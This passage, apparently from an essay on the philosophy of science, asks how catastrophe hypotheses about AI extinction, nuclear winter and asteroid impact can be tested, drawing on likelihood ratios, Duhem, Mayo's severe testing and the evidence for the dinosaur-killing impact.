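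If the number is a degree of belief, the outcome can't contradict it, but it can still count for or against the person who gave it. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2100 at 90% and an optimist puts it at 10%. The year 2101 arrives and people are still alive. The pessimist had given this outcome a probability of 0.1 and the optimist 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is

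0.9 / 0.1 = 9

in the optimist's favour. (A likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true.) Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now be 90% confident that the optimist had the better view. Someone who had been 99% confident in the pessimist has odds of 99 to 1, which fall to 11 to 1, and should still be about 92% confident in the pessimist. So survival would be strong evidence against the pessimist without being a refutation. If the pessimist had said 99.9%, the ratio would be 900.

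If everyone had died, the ratio would have been nine to one in the pessimist's favour, but nobody would have been left to calculate it. This selection effect complicates what survivors can infer from being alive.

We can learn something about which forecast is better before 2101. Suppose the pair made their forecasts at the end of 2025, and each assumed that the annual risk, given survival so far, would stay constant until 2100. The end of 2050 is a third of the way through that period, so the pessimist's probability of surviving until then is the cube root of 0.1, or about 46%, and the optimist's is the cube root of 0.9, or about 97%. Survival to 2050 would therefore favour the optimist by only about two to one. The pessimist's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would then fall from 90% to 78%, and the optimist's from 10% to 7%.

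The assumption of constant risk matters here. If both forecasters thought the danger would begin only when somebody built a superintelligence, and expected that to happen after 2050, survival until 2050 would favour neither. A forecaster who gives one figure for the whole century should therefore also say how the risk is spread over it.

The same arithmetic applies to Barnett's disagreement with MIRI. If nobody pauses AI development and humanity survives the century, the outcome will favour his view over MIRI's by more than four to one. If governments pause it, the figure above 80% no longer applies, because it was a forecast only for a world without a pause.

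Lower probabilities are much harder to tell apart. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* said that most people who want to slow AI down claim only something like an "at least 5%" chance that it could kill us. If we survive, that favours a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 5% by only 99 to 95. Forecasters can earn some trust by making many other predictions, if about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely happen, for example. But a good record on those predictions doesn't settle whether their estimates of extinction are reliable enough to guide policy.

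### Does falsifiability require a rival theory?

The same LessWrong discussion turned into a dispute about what "falsifiable" means. The post had suggested that an AI company stake its reputation on a public, testable claim about its ability to control its systems. The commenter 1a3orn replied that people who fear AI don't need a company's help, because they can make surprising predictions of their own. 1a3orn argued that if someone warned of an asteroid strike, we would want to know where in the sky to look for the asteroid before we moved into bunkers. Similarly, 1a3orn said, someone who understands intelligence well enough to be 99% sure of disaster should also be able to make predictions about what happens before it.

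Another commenter answered that people who fear AI had made such predictions about ten years earlier. They had said AGI would probably arrive within their lifetimes, AI research would not suffer another slump, and the resulting systems would act as agents and not merely as tools. (A third commenter pointed out that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had forecast AGI on a similar timescale in the 1990s.) These predictions conflicted with the view that AGI was remote, but not with the view that AGI was coming and would be harmless. The second commenter concluded that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival, so if pessimists and optimists make the same predictions, neither can accuse the other of being unfalsifiable.

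Likelihood ratios support this view. If two theories make some evidence equally probable, the ratio is 1 whichever theory comes first. A pessimist and an optimist may both expect ten peaceful years before anyone builds a superintelligence, in which case those peaceful years would not be evidence for either theory over the other. The argument "your theory is unfalsifiable, so mine is true" therefore fails.

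Popper's definition, however, doesn't mention a rival theory. "AI will kill everyone by 2050" and "AI will not kill everyone by 2050" each rule something out, while "AI may or may not kill everyone by 2050" rules out nothing, which is clear without comparing it to another theory.

Two theories that contradict each other can run very different risks of refutation. If an AI killed everyone next year, that would contradict "no AI will ever kill everyone", but a year without such a catastrophe contradicts neither this claim nor "some AI will one day kill everyone". Someone who holds the symmetric view can reply that an uneventful year is still slight evidence. If people who believe that some AI will one day kill everyone put the risk at 1% a year, each uneventful year favours "never" by 100 to 99, and a hundred of them favour it by about 2.7 to 1. This reply works only against believers who give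 a yearly figure. Those who give none avoid even this small risk, which is a fault by Popper's definition.

It seems best to keep "falsifiable" for Popper's property and to ask separately whether any evidence could distinguish two theories. Barnett's comment on MIRI's strategy conflates the two. He writes that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about the time before the disaster, and that their theories therefore "appear unfalsifiable". But a prediction is novel only compared with what others predict. If MIRI and its critics expect much the same events until somebody builds a superintelligence, the critics have no novel predictions either.

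Barnett has another argument, which doesn't depend on the word. Like Andreessen, he takes comfort from the record of past technologies. He thinks that record makes disaster improbable to begin with, so vague theoretical arguments shouldn't persuade anyone otherwise. This is a legitimate reason to prefer one theory over another while the evidence fits both. But superintelligence may not belong in the same class as past technologies, and MIRI clearly thinks it doesn't.

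According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers the complaint about predictions by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. This is sometimes true, though Barnett calls it a cop-out. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, yet it will almost certainly decay within an hour. The chance that it survives the hour, which is sixty half-lives, is about one in 10¹⁸. The same commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that beats any human even though no human can predict its moves. Barnett replied that this comparison assumes a contest between two sides, one of them a machine that wants to win, and that nobody has shown AGI will be like that.

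People can predict that a radioactive atom will eventually decay, or that Stockfish will win, because physicists have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms and Stockfish has won a great many games. Nobody has seen what happens after a superintelligence arrives, so confidence about that outcome needs some other basis.

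## Decisive tests, partial tests and how evidence adds up

The six-step argument works if science contains only claims that people can test decisively. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physics contains no such claims. If he was right, critics who call nuclear winter unscientific because it lacks a decisive test have to call physics unscientific too.

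### The speed of light in water

Newton and his followers thought that light consists of tiny projectiles, which water attracts as they enter it. The attraction would bend their path and speed them up, so light should travel about a third faster in water than in air. Christiaan Huygens, and later Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel, thought that light is a wave, which should travel about a quarter slower in water. François Arago saw that comparing the two speeds might settle the dispute, and in 1850 Léon Foucault made the comparison with a rapidly turning mirror. Light that had crossed the water made a greenish spot to the right of the colourless spot made by light that had crossed only air, which meant that light travels more slowly in water.

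Duhem rejected, on two grounds, the argument that this result proves the wave theory by elimination. The argument is that light is either projectiles or waves, and since projectiles would go faster in water than in air and light does not, light must be a wave.

The claim that light consists of projectiles implies that light travels faster in water than in air only when combined with assumptions about the forces that water exerts on the projectiles. Foucault's measurement contradicted this combination without showing which part was wrong, so a physicist could have kept the projectiles and changed the assumptions about forces. Duhem thought that physicists would have built a successful optics this way if they had cared enough to try. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is diseased without taking the patient apart, rather than to a watchmaker, who can examine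 each wheel separately.

Elimination also requires a complete list of rivals. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true, but physicists can never be sure they have thought of every explanation. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that light could be an electromagnetic disturbance, which wasn't on Arago's list, and in 1905 Einstein proposed that light's energy comes in discrete packets after all.

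Astronomers twice had to decide whether Newton's law of gravity or an auxiliary assumption was wrong. Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from the law. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and blamed an auxiliary assumption, the list of known planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury's orbit also turned by 43 seconds of arc per century (about an eightieth of a degree) more than they had calculated. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody could find it. This time the law was wrong, and Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the correct figure in 1915.

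The two failed predictions were logically alike. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, conclude that logic alone can't show what is to blame for a failed prediction, and that scientists use further information about the system to decide. In these two cases, astronomers got that information by pointing telescopes where the missing planets should have been.

If step 1 requires decisive tests in Duhem's sense, it excludes Newton's mechanics, Einstein's mechanics and the wave theory of light. Catastrophe hypotheses are then not special in lacking a decisive test, since even the catastrophe would not provide one. If a nuclear war burned a hundred cities and the next summer was cold, a sceptic could still blame a volcano. The war would provide very strong evidence about nuclear winter, but strictly speaking it would be another partial test.

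### Near enough to decisive

Critics can reply that Duhem set far too high a standard. Weber, in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, points out that Duhem's argument allows scientists to use only deduction, although evidence can strongly favour one hypothesis without logically excluding the others. Cassini (2015) therefore distinguishes crucial experiments from decisive ones. A crucial experiment can support one theory and count against its rivals without giving sufficient reason to accept or reject any of them. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that a crucial experiment doesn't have to exclude every possible rival.

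Weber gives the example of Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl's 1957 DNA experiment. James Watson and Francis Crick had suggested that the two strands of the double helix separate and each acts as a template for a new partner, so every copy contains one old strand and one new. Max Delbrück, who doubted that the strands could untwist fast enough, proposed that each copy is a patchwork of old and new pieces. Gunther Stent proposed that the original stays whole and the copy is entirely new.

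Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, which made their DNA heavy, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. They spun the DNA in a dense salt solution, where molecules collect at the level that matches their density. Under Stent's proposal, one generation should have produced a heavy band and a light band. Meselson and Stahl saw a single band halfway between, which fitted both of the other proposals. Under Delbrück's proposal, the next generation should have produced one band again, a little lighter than before. They saw two, one still at the halfway level and one light, as Watson and Crick's proposal required.

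Nearly all molecular biologists were convinced, but the result depended on an untested assumption. The halfway band might have consisted of heavy molecules joined end to end with light ones, which would have fit Stent's proposal. About five years later Ron Rolfe, a student of Meselson's, broke the DNA into smaller pieces with sound waves and found that its density did not change. Joined molecules would have broken up into heavy pieces and light ones. Weber thinks the experiment was already strong evidence for Watson and Crick's scheme in 1957, because their scheme explained the bands without any additional process, while Stent's needed some mysterious process that joined old molecules to new ones.

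Critics of catastrophe claims could therefore restate step 1 to say that a hypothesis is scientific only if someone can run a test about as good as Meselson and Stahl's. Duhem's argument doesn't refute this version, and no safe experiment of that quality exists for nuclear winter or superintelligence.

Requiring a decisive test still excludes too much. Meselson and Stahl had three clear proposals for how DNA replicates, and these predicted different results within two generations of bacteria, or a matter of hours. Climate scientists have no comparable experiment to show that people are warming the planet. Norton recounts that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based its 2021 assessment on more than 14,000 publications and called the human influence unequivocal. Similarly, no single study settled that cigarettes cause lung cancer.

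A critic could accept this and ask only that all the available tests *together* come close to deciding the matter. That is a reasonable standard for accepting a hypothesis as established. But it lets partial tests count, so the critic must argue that no collection of safe tests would be good enough, which doesn't follow from the direct test being dangerous.

### What makes a partial test worth running

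Some tests are worthless, and Mayo (2022) describes one in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*. Between 2007 and 2010, more than a hundred patients joined trials at Duke University in which researchers promised to match each person's chemotherapy to their tumour, using a predictive model. Researchers usually check such a model by fitting it to some of the data and seeing how well it predicts the rest. According to a student who raised concerns, the Duke team had removed more than half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best. When researchers at another cancer centre properly separated the data used for fitting from the data used for testing, the model predicted no better than chance.

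The model had passed its test, but it would have passed whether or not it worked. Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that it would probably have exposed a flaw in the claim if there had been one. If a method is practically guaranteed to produce agreement with a claim, its results are not evidence for it.

Mayo distinguishes a claim's being well tested from its being probable. Physicists thought the Higgs particle very probably existed long before about 2012, when they came to regard its existence as well tested. Someone persuaded by a theoretical argument for catastrophe may likewise think the catastrophe probable while admitting that nobody has tested the claim severely. Listeners can fairly ask whether a speaker means that the claim is probable or that it is well tested.

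Weber objects that there is always another possible error. After Rolfe's experiment, a sceptic could still have suggested that the old and new molecules were joined by bonds too strong for sound waves to break. No test would ever count as severe if researchers first had to exclude every error. This is a serious problem for an all-or-nothing standard, but Mayo's definition allows for degrees, and the claim about DNA was more severely tested after Rolfe's work than before it. Weber's other objection, which is harder to answer, is to ask what justifies the judgment that a test *would* have caught an error. Researchers can sometimes find out by trying the test on cases where they already know the answer, as they might check a smoke alarm by holding a match under it. Such cases may be hard to find for a machine unlike any that exists.

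A likelihood ratio, such as the nine to one between the optimist and the pessimist in 2101, expresses a similar idea as a number. Suppose a true hypothesis would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. If a false hypothesis would pass 90% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.06, and a pass is very weak evidence for the hypothesis. The peaceful chatbots that Andreessen cited are weak evidence for the same reason, since most people who fear superintelligence expected them too.

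The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* gives an everyday example. The owner of an iPod suspects that its shuffle function isn't random and leaves his favourite songs until last. He shuffles 116 tracks by Lucinda Williams, and the two he plays most come up at the very end. A random shuffle would do this about once in 6,670 attempts, whereas the result is nearly certain if his suspicion is correct. That makes the result thousands of times more likely if he is right than if the shuffle is random. This doesn't prove his suspicion, because a random shuffle can produce any order, but few people would still believe that this one was random.

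### Adding up the evidence

Evidence from several tests can be combined by multiplying the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of each new result, which is the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, a hypothesis with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Three partial tests with likelihood ratios of 2, 3 and 0.5 would raise those odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

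| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Result with a ratio of 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Result with a ratio of 3 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Result with a ratio of 0.5 | 3 to 9 | 25% |

None of the three tests comes close to settling the question, but together they raise the probability from 10% to 25%. A fourth result with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave it at 25%, however expensive the test. The order of the results doesn't matter, but an advocate who reported only the two favourable ones would arrive at 40%.

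Weak evidence can add up to a strong case. Eight results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to about 97%, provided each ratio takes account of the results already counted. Suppose, though, that all eight come from one instrument, and there is a 10% chance that it's faulty in a way that produces favourable readings whether or not the hypothesis is true. Then favourable readings have at least a 10% chance of appearing even if the hypothesis is false, so their combined ratio can't exceed 10, however many there are. A probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) could rise to about 53% at most (odds of 10 to 9).

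The claim that the instrument works is what Duhem called an auxiliary assumption, and a mistake in it would make every result that depends on it unreliable. Researchers can address this problem by testing the instrument or by using another method with different weaknesses. The case against cigarettes was strong partly because it drew on different kinds of evidence. A flaw in the way doctors recorded deaths could not have produced tumours in laboratory animals.

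### Chains of events

Many catastrophe hypotheses describe several events that must all happen. Consider a village below an old dam. The decisive test of whether the dam will destroy the village is to fill the reservoir and wait. For the disaster to happen this winter, rain must fill the reservoir, the full reservoir must break the dam, and the flood must reach the village before it spreads out across the valley. Suppose that the probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, where each figure assumes that the earlier events have taken place. The probability of disaster by this route is then

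0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10%.

Engineers can't break the dam to see what happens, but they can drill samples from it. If the concrete is poor, they might raise the second figure from 0.5 to 0.8, which would bring the total to 16%. If the concrete is excellent, they might lower that figure to 0.05, which would bring the total to 1%.

A chain is thus easier to discredit than to establish, because one very improbable link makes the whole disaster very improbable, while good evidence for one link leaves the doubts about the others. Even if heavy rain and the collapse of the dam were both certain, the probability of disaster would be only 25%, because the villagers would still not know where the water would go. If nobody can test that last link, studying the rain or the concrete can't raise the total above 25%.

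The ceiling also depends on who is estimating. A villager who puts the last link at 0.9 gets a total of 36%, and a neighbour who puts it at 0.01 gets 0.4%. They agree about the weather and the dam, yet one thinks disaster ninety times as likely as the other does. A survey of the valley might bring them closer, but more samples of concrete wouldn't. Atmospheric scientists can study nuclear winter as such a chain and test many of its links, while the last link in the usual case for disaster from AI is the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built.

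The calculation covers only one chain of events that could lead to disaster. A low total for that chain doesn't show that the dam is safe if it could also fail in an earthquake.

### When partial tests can replace a decisive one

Partial tests can stand in for the decisive test of a catastrophe hypothesis under three conditions. Its supporters must state in advance the links between the tests and the catastrophe, each link must be able to fail, and it must be possible to gather evidence on whether the test results extrapolate to the catastrophe itself.

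Suppose the concrete is excellent, and a worried villager says the real danger was always the rock under the dam. The villager may be right, and scientists often revise a hypothesis after a disappointing result. But the concrete samples aren't evidence for the new version, so somebody has to examine the rock. If the villager never wrote down the original chain, nobody can tell that it failed, and the fear of the dam will seem to have survived a test.

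Links can also be true by definition, such as "a weak enough dam will break when the reservoir is full". Duhem discusses a similar case from physics, Édouard Le Roy's argument that no experiment could contradict the law that a freely falling body accelerates at a constant rate. Le Roy argued this because, if a body's acceleration varied, physicists would say that something was obstructing it and that it wasn't falling freely. Duhem answered that physicists could also call the fall free and give up the theory. People who never take that option have turned their law into a definition. Every link must be able to fail a test, because a link that can't fail has never passed a test and limits the total just as the unsurveyed valley does.

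The remaining problem is extrapolation. Engineers crush a sample the size of a drinks can, but the dam has to hold back a lake for decades. They can also test whether the strength of small blocks predicts the strength of blocks ten times larger. If it does, that is some evidence that the results will carry over to the dam.

Sometimes a fact about how things work can serve the same purpose. Norton describes how Darwin argued from pigeons. Breeders had produced striking new varieties by choosing which birds to mate, and Darwin inferred that scarcity could gradually change wild populations in a similar way. His inference depended on the facts that wild animals also inherit traits and that some of those traits affect which animals survive. People could check both facts, even though nobody could watch a new species form over a million years.

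There may still be an error on the far side of the gap that no test on the near side would reveal. Newton's law of gravity passed two centuries of tests, but nearly all of them were unable to distinguish it from Einstein's better theory, because the two give almost the same results unless gravity is very strong or bodies move very fast. Newton's law was therefore severely tested for cannonballs and comets but hardly tested at all for conditions near a black hole. The discrepancy appeared in the orbit of Mercury, where the two theories differ more than for any other planet because Mercury is the fastest and the closest to the Sun. To learn whether a result holds across a gap, researchers should look for cases like Mercury's, as near to the far side as they can safely get. If there are none, their tests of the other links can't replace the decisive test.

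## Unrepeatable events: from dinosaur extinction to asteroid hazard

Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, wrote that hypotheses about the remote past "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific". If he was right, palaeontologists have no scientific account of what killed the dinosaurs, and cosmologists have none of the big bang. His argument closely resembles the charge against catastrophe hypotheses. For hypotheses about the past, the decisive test is unavailable because the event is over and cannot be repeated.

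Popper disagreed with this argument, though people who make it often have him in mind. In a letter to *New Scientist* in August 1980, he complained that some readers thought he had denied that palaeontology and the other historical sciences were scientific. He wrote that scientists can in many cases test hypotheses about unique events, because these hypotheses often have testable implications about the future or the past. "In many cases" allows for exceptions, and whether a particular hypothesis can be tested depends largely on the evidence the event left behind.

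### Traces and smoking guns

The philosopher Carol Cleland, in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), describes how scientists test claims about the past. They start from puzzling traces, which are present effects that let people infer a past event. They propose several explanations that can't all be true, then look for a further trace, which Cleland calls a smoking gun, that one of them explains better than the others. A smoking gun shows only which of the available explanations is best, and a new discovery or idea may overturn that judgment. Like Duhem, Cleland thinks that no science, historical or experimental, has crucial tests.

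Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart. This explained why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and why rocks and fossils match on the two sides of the Atlantic. His opponents thought that the Earth's crust moved only up and down as the planet cooled and shrank. They could explain less, but Wegener couldn't say what would push a continent sideways. Decisive evidence came decades later, when oceanographers found stripes of alternating magnetism in the sea floor, symmetrical on either side of a volcanic ridge in the middle of the Atlantic. New crust evidently forms at the ridge and moves outwards. Even then, most geologists didn't accept drift until a few years later, when the theory of plate tectonics supplied a mechanism.

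Cleland's general reason for expecting smoking guns to exist comes from the philosopher David Lewis. An event usually has many separate effects, and many different small sets of them are each enough, given the laws of nature, to infer the event. Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a baseball breaks a window, for example, it scatters glass across the floor, and a detective needs only a few of the pieces, in any of many combinations, to infer what happened. This is also why the perfect crime is so difficult. A burglar who wipes away the fingerprints still has to remove the footprints, each one separately.

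The asymmetry doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the traces or understand them. Cleland also allows that a few traces may make an event highly probable but not certain. High probability is enough for her argument, since experiments don't provide certainty either.

In 1976 two Viking spacecraft tested Martian soil for microbes by adding radioactive nutrients. The soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil full of microbes would on Earth, but not after the lander had heated it to 160°C for three hours. Both results suggested life, but when a sample got a second dose of nutrients, no new burst of gas followed, and some of the earlier gas began to disappear. Nobody had expected this, and the landers couldn't run the further experiments that might have explained it. Most scientists came to attribute the results to a reactive chemical in the soil, though two of the original investigators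 continued to insist that they had found life.

The Viking tests were experiments with a control planned in advance, yet they did not settle whether there was life on Mars. Experiments are powerful mainly because researchers can repeat them with one condition changed. Even if people survived a global catastrophe, they couldn't repeat it without the suspected cause, so it would be a poor experiment in this respect.

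### The end of the Cretaceous

The extinction that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago wiped out an estimated 75 to 85% of all species. Before 1980, palaeontologists had proposed disease, a changing climate, volcanoes, a nearby exploding star and an asteroid as causes. Most of them suspected that nobody would ever know which was right, according to Cleland's *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (2011).

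The geologist Walter Alvarez originally wanted to know how long the thin layer of clay that marks the end of the Cretaceous period had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives in meteorite dust at a steady rate. They expected a tiny amount but found about ten parts per billion, roughly thirty times as much as in the limestone above and below the clay. Other researchers found the same excess around the world.

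Most of the Earth's iridium sank into the interior when the planet formed, but many asteroids still contain plenty. Volcanoes can also bring iridium up, and huge eruptions took place in India around the time of the extinction. So the iridium counted against disease and most other explanations, but asteroids and volcanoes both remained possible causes.

In 1984 a second team reported that the clay contained grains of quartz with crossing sets of parallel fractures, which only enormous pressure can produce. Geologists had found such grains only in meteorite craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. Some suggested that violent eruptions might also make them, but fieldwork didn't support this. The iridium was probable under both remaining explanations, so its likelihood ratio did little to separate them, but the quartz was probable only if there had been an impact. Together, the iridium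 and quartz convinced most geologists that an asteroid or comet 10 to 15 kilometres wide had struck the Earth.

Geologists also looked for the crater, though they wouldn't have given up the hypothesis without one. Oceans cover about 70% of the planet, and the sea floor slowly sinks back into the interior. Suppose a crater therefore had only a 30% chance of surviving where somebody could find it. The probability of finding none would be 70% if the impact had happened and nearly 100% if it hadn't. Failing to find one would then be weak evidence against the impact, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. Finding a crater of the right size and age would be strong evidence for the impact, because such a crater would be very unlikely without one.

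They did find one, the Chicxulub crater, which is roughly 200 kilometres across and lies buried on the northern coast of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Cleland thinks the matter was largely settled by then, though popular accounts often treat the crater as the decisive discovery. A crater by itself would also have been hard to connect with extinctions on the other side of the world, whereas the iridium and the quartz lie in the same layer almost everywhere.

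An impact at the right time still might not have caused the extinctions. From the fossils known in 1980, palaeontologists couldn't tell whether species had vanished within a few years or dwindled over as much as 500,000 years, and some species seemed to have been in decline before the asteroid arrived. When palaeontologists examined the rocks more closely, they found that ammonites, shelled relatives of the squid, continue right up to the clay and then stop. In places, abundant pollen from flowering plants also stops at the clay, and masses of fern spores lie above it. Ferns quickly colonise devastated ground, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980. This evidence persuaded most palaeontologists that the impact had caused the extinctions.

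The asteroid hypothesis thus had at least two parts, the impact and its effect on living things, and each needed its own evidence. Scientists tested it well even though they could not repeat the global catastrophe it describes.

### Loose predictions and lost traces

Derek Turner, a philosopher at Connecticut College, argues in *Historical geology* (2013) that scientists who study the past make more predictions than Cleland allows. Cleland had argued that nobody could have deduced the iridium layer from the impact, because some meteorites contain little iridium and geological processes might have scattered whatever fell. Turner replies that these are different points. If the asteroid may have lacked iridium, the hypothesis doesn't strictly predict any. If the iridium fell but may since have disappeared, the hypothesis does predict it, but the prediction isn't risky, because supporters could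 blame geological processes if no iridium were found.

Turner suggests a looser definition of prediction, in which a hypothesis predicts a piece of evidence, relative to a rival, if it makes that evidence more probable than the rival does. An asteroid impact makes a layer of iridium more probable than a pandemic does, so in this sense the asteroid hypothesis predicted the layer, even though no one had thought to look for it.

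The two philosophers also disagree about Peter Ward's work on ammonites. Ward expected them to vanish abruptly at the clay if the asteroid had killed them. On the Spanish coast they disappeared about ten metres below it, which he took to mean tens of thousands of years before the impact. In France he found them right up to the boundary. Cleland calls his expectation a "vague prognostication", since it amounts to saying that suitable rocks exist somewhere. Turner thinks it counts as a prediction, because it could have been wrong and nobody had fitted the hypothesis to the fossils in the French cliffs beforehand.

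Turner seems to be right about this, but such predictions have a weakness. Ward could attribute the bad result in Spain to gaps in the fossil record, so a failed prediction would have weakened the hypothesis less than a successful one supported it. That is acceptable where gaps really are common and where the rival hypothesis, a slow decline, makes the French result improbable. People who predict a future catastrophe can make equally loose predictions, and their critics should ask whether the problem blamed for a failure really is common and whether the rival hypothesis makes a success improbable.

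Turner's other objection, which draws on his earlier work, is that natural processes destroy information about the past so often that the asymmetry of overdetermination is little help, and rival hypotheses may never be decided. His example was the colour of dinosaurs. In 2008, however, Jakob Vinther and colleagues found grains of pigment in a fossil feather from a Cretaceous bird, and within two years researchers were working out the colours of feathered dinosaurs. Cleland concludes that time degrades traces more often than it destroys them, so better instruments may recover information that seemed lost.

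One success doesn't show how often this will happen. Scientists have examined a meteorite from Mars, ALH84001, about as closely as any rock on Earth. Its tiny magnetic crystals closely resemble those some bacteria make, and in 1998 the team that studied them called them a smoking gun for Martian life. Most scientists wanted to rule out a chemical origin first, or to see a second trace that was just as hard to explain without life. Searches have not found a second trace like that.

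Scientists can also lose confidence in a smoking gun. In 2002 Cleland reported that a growing number of scientists blamed an asteroid for an even larger extinction about 250 million years ago, partly because the rocks contained carbon molecules with gases from space trapped inside them. By 2011 she was calling the extinction "still mysterious", and many geologists now blame eruptions in Siberia. Popper's phrase "in many cases" was about right. Gee is wrong to dismiss every hypothesis about the past, but scientists may never settle some of them.

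### No traces of the future

Cleland's argument works for the dinosaur extinction because the asteroid has already struck and left traces that geologists can study. A future catastrophe hasn't left any, so a defender of catastrophe hypotheses can't simply argue that people who study nuclear war or AI can do without experiments because geologists do.

Lewis's asymmetry makes forecasts harder. A short circuit may burn a house down, but only if there is something flammable nearby and the sprinklers fail. An investigator can work back from the damage to the short circuit, but someone who sees only the short circuit can't tell whether there will be a fire. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, makes the same comparison with volcanoes. A small sample of ash is enough to infer a past eruption, but predicting one requires knowing about many conditions,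 any one of which could prevent it.

Turner points out that nobody can manipulate the past, so people who study it depend on whatever traces happen to survive. The future has left no traces, but people can act on it. Before a fire, for example, an electrician can inspect the wiring, test the sprinklers and set fire to a sample of the curtains in a laboratory. Each test covers only one part of how a fire would unfold, and together they make up for the missing traces only to the extent that the electrician has thought of everything that matters.

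Computer models don't remove this difficulty. Early simulations of a "snowball Earth", a planet covered in ice, suggested that it would never thaw. The modellers had left out volcanoes, which would have kept releasing carbon dioxide until the air warmed and the ice melted. Geologists could discover the omission because they had evidence that the Earth had frozen and recovered. If the modellers had been forecasting a future freeze, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

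Some events are nevertheless as easy to predict as to reconstruct. Astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead because very little besides gravity affects the motion of the Moon. The path of an asteroid is nearly as simple, which is largely why scientists who began by explaining an ancient catastrophe can say something useful about a future one.

### From old craters to future impacts

Some research on the past looks for patterns across many cases rather than a smoking gun. Turner describes how palaeontologists search databases of thousands of fossils for patterns that no single fossil could establish, such as the tendency of animals to be smaller just after a mass extinction. Scientists similarly count craters to estimate a rate from many unrepeatable impacts.

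The Moon is the best place to count, because it has no rain or moving plates to erase its craters. Astronauts brought back rocks from several of its plains, and laboratories measured their ages. If a surface of area *A* and age *T* has *N* craters above a certain size, such craters have formed at an average rate of

*N* / (*A* × *T*).

After adjusting for the Earth's size and stronger gravity, scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit us. (The Earth's own record is less reliable, partly because a recent impact big enough to wipe out humanity would have left no one to study it.) These estimates and telescope counts of asteroids suggest that one at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth very roughly every 500,000 years. The chance of such an impact in any century is therefore about 100/500,000, or 1 in 5,000.

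This estimate makes the well-supported assumption that asteroids will keep arriving at about the same rate. Lunar craters suggest that the rate has varied by no more than a factor of a few over the past three billion years, and astronomers can count the existing asteroids that would do the damage.

Tests have also come from natural experiments, which are events that nobody arranged but that provide conditions close to those of a test people want. In 1993 Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, that Jupiter's gravity had pulled apart into about twenty pieces. Astronomers correctly calculated that the pieces would hit Jupiter in July 1994. The comet's path was straightforward to calculate, but the effects of the impacts were much less certain, and some astronomers had expected to see almost nothing. The largest impacts left dark scars about as wide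 as the Earth.

On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded in the air near Chelyabinsk, Russia, with the energy of about 500,000 tonnes of TNT. The shock wave broke windows across the city and injured some 1,500 people. No telescope had detected the asteroid, which came from the direction of the Sun. Peter Brown and colleagues compared the explosion with other recorded blasts and concluded that asteroids tens of metres wide might be hitting the Earth up to ten times as often as telescope surveys had suggested. Scientists could therefore use this natural experiment to correct their estimates of how often such asteroids hit, as well as how much damage they do.

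These cases also reduce how far scientists have to extrapolate. Nobody has watched a one-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth, but its size lies between that of the Chelyabinsk object and that of the asteroid that ended the Cretaceous, so scientists can estimate its effects by interpolating between known impacts. They still disagree about how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide.

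Sky surveys go further by replacing the average rate with a list of known asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how complete the list is by searching again. If 95% of the large asteroids found in a new search are already listed, the list probably contains about 95% of all large asteroids, unless both searches tend to miss the same kinds. Astronomers think they have found about that share of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of these will hit the Earth in the next century. Only the undiscovered 5% still pose a risk, so the estimated chance of an impact by an asteroid this large in the next century falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000. The list is much less complete for smaller asteroids. By 2025, astronomers had found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres.

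### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%, and on 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate rose to 3.1% in February. Further observations soon ruled out an impact on the Earth, but by June the estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon was 4.3%, according to Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*.

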